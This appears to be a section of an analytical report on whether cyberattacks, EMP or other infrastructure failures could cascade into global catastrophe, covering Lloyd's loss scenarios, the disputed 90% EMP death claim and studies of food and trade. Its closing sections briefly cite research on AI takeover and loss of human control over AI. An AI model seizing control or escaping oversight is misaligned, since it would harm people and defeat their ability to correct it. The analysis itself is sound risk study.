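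Even the extreme loss is only about 1.4% of world output in 2015, spread over several years. Lloyd's expects deaths from heat, accidents and failing hospital generators. At the rate seen in real blackouts, roughly 10 deaths per million person-days, the three versions of the scenario would kill between about 3,500 and 13,000 people. That would be a national disaster, but not global harm in either sense.

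Lloyd's designed the scenario to examine insurance policies, not to represent the worst possible attack, so it tried to avoid an event in which the US government would step in to cover insurers' costs. It also warned insurers not to treat cyberattacks as unlimited in scale, since attackers have to get past defences and risk getting caught.

### An attack on payments

Lloyd's (2023) published a scenario with much wider reach, in which attackers disable a major payment system used around the world. Customers cannot pay for goods, banks cannot clear payments, and lending between banks stops. The estimated cost is $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan.

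The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of losses at three levels of severity. Lloyd's puts losses at $2.2 trillion for the mildest level, which has 84% of the weight, and $16 trillion for the most extreme. These figures and the published weights imply about $9 trillion for the middle level.

| Scenario | Five-year loss | Share of one year's world output at the time | Share of five years' output |
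| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackout, mildest | $243 billion | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| Blackout, extreme | $1,024 billion | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Payments, mildest | $2.2 trillion | 2% | 0.4% |
| Payments, average | $3.5 trillion | 3% | 0.7% |
| Payments, extreme | $16 trillion | 15% | 3% |

By this measure the average payment attack would cost somewhat less than the 2008 financial crisis, and the extreme one over three times as much. Both would have global reach, because they would harm trade and production on several continents at once. But lost GDP doesn't measure deaths, and even in the extreme case the world economy would still produce about 97% of its normal output over the five years.

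Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* uses each country's online trade and the importance of its financial sector to estimate its loss, then adds up the losses across countries. It projects full recovery by the third year. At the extreme level, the attackers not only interrupt service but also corrupt transaction records and their backups, so people stop trusting the records. Emergency lending by central banks cannot fix this kind of attack.

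The weakest assumption in Lloyd's *Illuminating cyber crime* is that the attackers can reach tens of thousands of networks at once through software that financial firms share. Lloyd's also writes that most payment companies have their own in-house software, with "potentially few common dependencies". If so, the attackers would have to break into many different systems separately, which is far harder.

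The probabilities are hard to interpret because Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32% chance over the next five years but also calls it a one-in-30-year event, which would mean a chance of about 16% over the same period. No attack at any of the three levels has happened, so the figures cannot come from counting past cases.

### From a long outage to mass death

An outage would cause mass death only if it cut people off from water, medical care or food for long enough to kill them. Water supplies can fail within hours or days, as pumps stop and storage tanks empty. Sewage then becomes dangerous, because treatment works need power too. In Iraq, bombing destroyed most of the electricity supply in 1991, and the demographer Beth Daponte estimated that about 111,000 of some 18 million people died that year from the war's effects on health. Sanctions and an uprising also contributed, so the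 share of deaths caused by the loss of power is unknown.

Fuel supplies limit how long other services can continue. Hospitals, water utilities and telephone companies often have backup generators, but many store only enough fuel for a few days. Filling stations need electricity to pump fuel, and tanker drivers need working roads and a way to receive instructions. A fuel shortage can therefore disable backups that had been working independently of one another.

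In 2011 the German parliament's technology assessment office studied a hypothetical two-week blackout across several German states. It expected that very many people would die or suffer harm by the end of the first week, and that local and regional authorities would be unable to cope alone. The study traced how each service depends on electricity, but there was no comparable German blackout to check the result against.

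There is little evidence about what happens once a cascade disrupts food distribution. Shops hold only a few days' supply, and refrigerated food spoils. Yet no modern blackout has caused a famine, partly because food always came in from elsewhere. A scenario in which millions starve has to assume that trucks, trains and ships cannot bring in enough food for weeks, and that people cannot travel to where the food is.

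On 1 September 2024, before most of the maize harvest, the United States had about 100 million tonnes of maize and wheat in storage. A person can get 2,100 calories a day from roughly 0.6 kg of grain, so 340 million people would need about 75 million tonnes a year. The stock could in principle have fed everyone for more than a year, although most of it was animal feed or unmilled grain stored far from the big cities.

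*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) also finds that the United States has larger food reserves per person than most other countries, which would give it time to develop other foods. But the study examines a disaster that destroys agriculture and leaves infrastructure intact, whereas in a long blackout the food would exist and the problem would be moving it.

Fertiliser and trade matter more in later months. A blackout of a few weeks would not affect most harvests, but one that stopped factories, fuel refineries and ports on several continents until the next planting season could reduce the amount of food in the world, as well as people's access to it.

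### The claim that nine in ten Americans would die

People who warn about long blackouts often say that one lasting a year would kill up to 90% of Americans. An electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded high in the atmosphere, can damage electronics across a large area, and Pry (2014) told Congress that one could lead to such a blackout and death toll. Lead Stories (2023) traced a similar warning to a private task force, which attributed the figure to an official commission on EMP attacks.

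The best-known source is an exchange at a July 2008 congressional hearing, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a then-unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack kills 90% of the population within a year, and asked William Graham, the commission's chairman, whether this was realistic. Graham said it was "in the correct range". He admitted that nobody had experience of such a loss, but thought a basically rural economy could sustain about 30 million people, a tenth of the population.

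This exchange has led critics to say that the estimate comes from a novel. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, a defence of the commission, calls that a falsehood. It quotes a witness named Wood, who reasoned that the country would be left with what it had in the 1880s and that most people would die. Graham also gave a similar reason. The estimate therefore doesn't depend entirely on the novel, but a comparison with an earlier economy is not a calculation of how many people would die.

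Other official-sounding versions have the same weakness. Power Magazine reports that James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, told a Senate committee there were two estimates of the death toll, two-thirds of the population and 90%, and referred senators to the commission's 2008 report. That report warns that many people could die but contains no model that produces either figure.

The historical comparison could be wrong in either direction. About 50 million people lived in the United States in 1880, but its farms could have fed more, since the population was growing fast and the country exported about a third of its wheat. Modern Americans would also begin with stored food and better crop varieties. On the other hand, farmers in 1880 had working animals, hand tools and the skill to use them, which most people today lack.

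A crude extrapolation from real blackouts, at 10 deaths per million person-days, gives about 1.2 million deaths if 340 million Americans lost power for a year. This is probably much too low, because people in those blackouts received outside help. But the 90% figure would mean about 306 million deaths, nearly 250 times as many. Almost all of the difference comes from assumptions about food, water and public order that no blackout has tested.

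The siege of Leningrad gives some idea of what happens when food stops arriving. From September 1941, the German army cut the city off by land, and perhaps 800,000 of its roughly 2.5 million civilians died before the siege ended. Supplies came in across a frozen lake, and the authorities evacuated many people by the same route. Hunger on this scale can kill a large share of a population, but the city did not lose nine in ten of its people, even though the enemy was bombarding it and blocking its food.

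The initial damage in this scenario is also uncertain. Graham said that protective equipment worked properly in the 2003 blackout and left the grid undamaged, so operators could restart it within about two days, but he expected an EMP to destroy that equipment. The industry-funded Electric Power Research Institute concluded in 2019 that one burst could black out several states but would probably not collapse the whole American grid or destroy many large transformers. Supporters of the commission reject that conclusion. Graham also named a widespread, well-coordinated cyberattack as a catastrophic threat, but no cyberattack has done anything like the physical damage his EMP scenario requires.

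The claim that most Americans would die is therefore a guess by people with relevant expertise, and the public evidence cannot support a specific figure. The claim also concerns only one country. Losing 306 million people would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but it would be less than 4% of the world's population. Deaths would have to spread well beyond the United States to reach the common threshold of 10%.

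### Growing food without industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) examines what would happen if infrastructure failed almost everywhere, which it calls "global catastrophic infrastructure loss". It assumes that the world's electricity fails and that the production of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides stops. The possible causes it lists are several high-altitude nuclear explosions, an extreme solar storm, globally coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that essential workers stay at home.

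One study examined maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. It used maps that divide the world's farmland into small squares to estimate how yields in each square depend on fertiliser, manure, pesticides, irrigation, machinery and climate. It then used the same relationship to predict yields with reduced industrial inputs.

| Period | Inputs available | Fall in yields |
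| --- | --- | --- |
| First year | Rationed stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides | 15% to 37%, depending on the crop |
| Later years | No stocks left | 35% to 48%, depending on the crop |

In parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia, crop yields could fall by as much as 75%. Most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

These figures are probably too low. Moersdorf and colleagues lacked the data to include improved crop varieties, whose seed often comes from specialised companies. Jehn, Moersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Can we feed everyone without our modern infrastructure and industry?*, called the results an "optimistic scenario" because the model left out important factors. The figures also measure output per hectare, so they don't count land that farmers can't plough or harvest because their tractors have no fuel.

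The model was trained on data from places where people have long farmed by hand, which is different from suddenly losing machinery. A farmer in Iowa who ran out of diesel would have no oxen and few neighbours to help with the harvest. But people could adapt by moving to farms, planting different crops or building simpler tools. A commentator on the study, quoted in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?*, stressed that farmers respond to economic incentives, which a fixed statistical relationship leaves out.

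After a 48% fall in yields, the world could in theory still grow enough food for everyone, but only if people ate crops they now feed to animals and could move food from regions with a surplus to regions without enough. Berners-Lee and colleagues estimated in 2018 that farmers grew crops containing about 5,900 calories per person per day, compared with an average need of about 2,350. Animals eat much of the difference, and some becomes fuel or goes to waste. If all crops fell by 48%, about 3,100 calories per person per day would remain.

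### Trade after the loss

Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) examined that movement of food in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*. They applied Moersdorf and colleagues' yield losses for the years after stocks run out to 2022 trade in the same four crops. Most countries lost between 25% and 50% of their imports. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cool the climate and reduce median wheat yields by a similar amount, but in that scenario most countries lost between 50% and 100% of their imports, mainly because the biggest exporters suffered most.

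Both results depend on the assumption that a country's exports fall by the same percentage as its yields. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls by 30%, the model cuts its exports to 21 tonnes. But a government that kept feeding its own people the usual 70 tonnes would have nothing left to export. Several countries restricted food exports during the price rises of 2007 and 2008, when global shortages were far smaller than this.

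The rule could also be too pessimistic, since a country might feed less grain to its animals and keep exporting. Countries in the model also cannot find new suppliers. Jehn and colleagues make a larger omission by leaving out every other effect of losing the world's industry. Without fuel for ships or power for ports, a country could lose imports even if its supplier still had grain.

Neither paper models how a cyberattack could bring down the world's electricity. Moersdorf and colleagues note that attacks so far have been limited in scope. They estimate how much food farmers could grow if nearly everything else had already failed and stayed broken past the first year. Their work gives a serious reason to store food and prepare ways of farming without industry, but it does not estimate how likely a cascade is to create those conditions.

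### What could link separate systems

A cascade stops at the edge of its coupled system, so a blackout on several continents would need something else to link their grids. The most obvious candidate is shared software, because one flaw could start local cascades in several grids on the same day. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and the October 2026 attack on refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets both disabled equipment at many separate organisations at once, though neither brought down a power grid. But if a flaw stops equipment without damaging it, engineers can still replace the software or switch to manual control.

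An attacker could also strike separate grids at the same time without relying on a shared flaw, but this would multiply the work and the chances of discovery, as the earlier calculations showed. A severe solar storm could hit several grids within hours, although the strong storm of May 2024 caused no large blackouts.

In a war, more of the conditions for global harm are likely to occur together. Governments have a motive to attack many systems, can keep attacking as crews make repairs, and may block aid. A wider war would also cut off the kind of foreign equipment that helped Ukraine. A nuclear war would damage infrastructure even more, but the blasts, radiation and cold would cause much of the harm, so cascading failures would not account for every death.

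Damage to one grid can delay repairs to another, even if they share no power lines or software, because both may be waiting for large transformers from the same factories. Suppose factories worldwide could spare 200 transformers a year for emergencies. If one country loses 100, making the replacements takes about six months once production starts. If ten countries lose 100 each, it takes five years, even if no failure spreads between their grids. It takes longer if some of the factories have also lost power.

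Competition between countries for equipment is the most plausible way for regional damage to become much worse than the sum of its parts. A person who has been without electricity for a week is no worse off if ten countries are affected than if only one is, but after several months, the number of other countries waiting for the same equipment matters a great deal.

### Does the world become more fragile as it grows more complex?

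David Manheim proposed what he called the fragile world hypothesis in a 2020 paper. It builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that some technologies, such as an easily made weapon of mass destruction, could make devastation nearly inevitable unless the world changes how it governs itself. Manheim suggested that devastation may not require such an invention, because technological progress can make civilisation so complex and interdependent that it becomes fragile by default.

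A company that keeps a month's stock of parts pays for the warehouse itself, while most of the benefit of avoiding a wider breakdown goes to other people. A rival that keeps only two days' stock has lower costs and may drive the careful company out of business. If competition has this effect in every industry, the economy can become less able to survive a large shock even as small disruptions become easier to handle.

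Some evidence supports parts of Manheim's argument that the world system is fragile. Dense banking networks absorb small losses but can spread large ones, and the world depends on a few countries for most of its staple crops. But interdependence also gives people more places to buy from. Germany replaced Russian gas with imports from elsewhere, and a region struck by drought can buy grain grown on another continent. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it predicted how large a shock the world could survive, because a long run without collapse is equally consistent with a fragile system and a sturdy one.

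In a 2025 paper, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who works on AI, contrasts "decisive" AI risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller AI-related harms weaken institutions, economies and public trust until an event that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

On Kasirzadeh's account, an attacker might cause a disaster with modest means if years of fraud, cyberattacks and political conflict had already used up emergency funds and made people distrust official advice. Studying only the final attack on infrastructure would then miss most of the cause. But societies also recover between shocks and often learn from them, as power companies do after blackouts, so damage accumulates only if it arrives faster than people repair it. Kasirzadeh shows that this could happen, but does not establish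 that it is happening.

### The case that cascades limit themselves

The main reason to doubt both accounts is that outside help, substitution and repair could limit the damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that severe disruption involving AI does not automatically become a global catastrophe, because emergency institutions, alternative suppliers and fallback procedures can contain it. A connection between systems is also not enough to show that a failure in one will spread to the others.

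This disagreement is partly about repair time. Failures keep spreading between services only while the branching ratio λ is above 1, and λ depends on how long repairs take:

λ = failures caused per week × weeks until repair

Suppose that a disabled service brings down 0.2 others a week on average until it is repaired. If repairs take two weeks, λ is 0.4 and the disruption dies out. With the same dependence between services but ten-week repairs, λ is 2 and the disruption grows.

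In every large cascade described so far, unaffected regions could help keep repair times short. These cases are good evidence that a regional failure will not usually grow into a global one, but they don't show what would happen if the regions providing help lost power too. The self-limiting argument is therefore stronger for an attack on one grid than for a war or a common flaw that damages equipment on several continents. With damage that widespread, Manheim's concern about lost stocks and skills and Kasirzadeh's concern about weakened institutions would both matter more, because these problems could slow repairs.

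A disruption that affected several continents for weeks would have global reach even if it killed relatively few people. A global catastrophe would need hundreds of millions of deaths. The food studies suggest that this would take a failure lasting many months in most of the world's main farming regions, together with a breakdown in sharing the remaining food. None of the scenarios here demonstrates how a limited attack could lead to a catastrophe on that scale, but they don't rule it out.

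Extinction is a much higher threshold than global harm. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) classify ways people could lose control of AI, and they separate harms that are difficult but possible to contain from the permanent loss of all humanity. Even a very long blackout belongs in the first group. About a billion people lived without electricity in 1800, and some 700 million still do. To cause extinction, a disaster would also have to kill people who never depended on the grid, and an infrastructure cascade could not reach most of them. Existential catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh uses the term, is a lower threshold than extinction because it also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.
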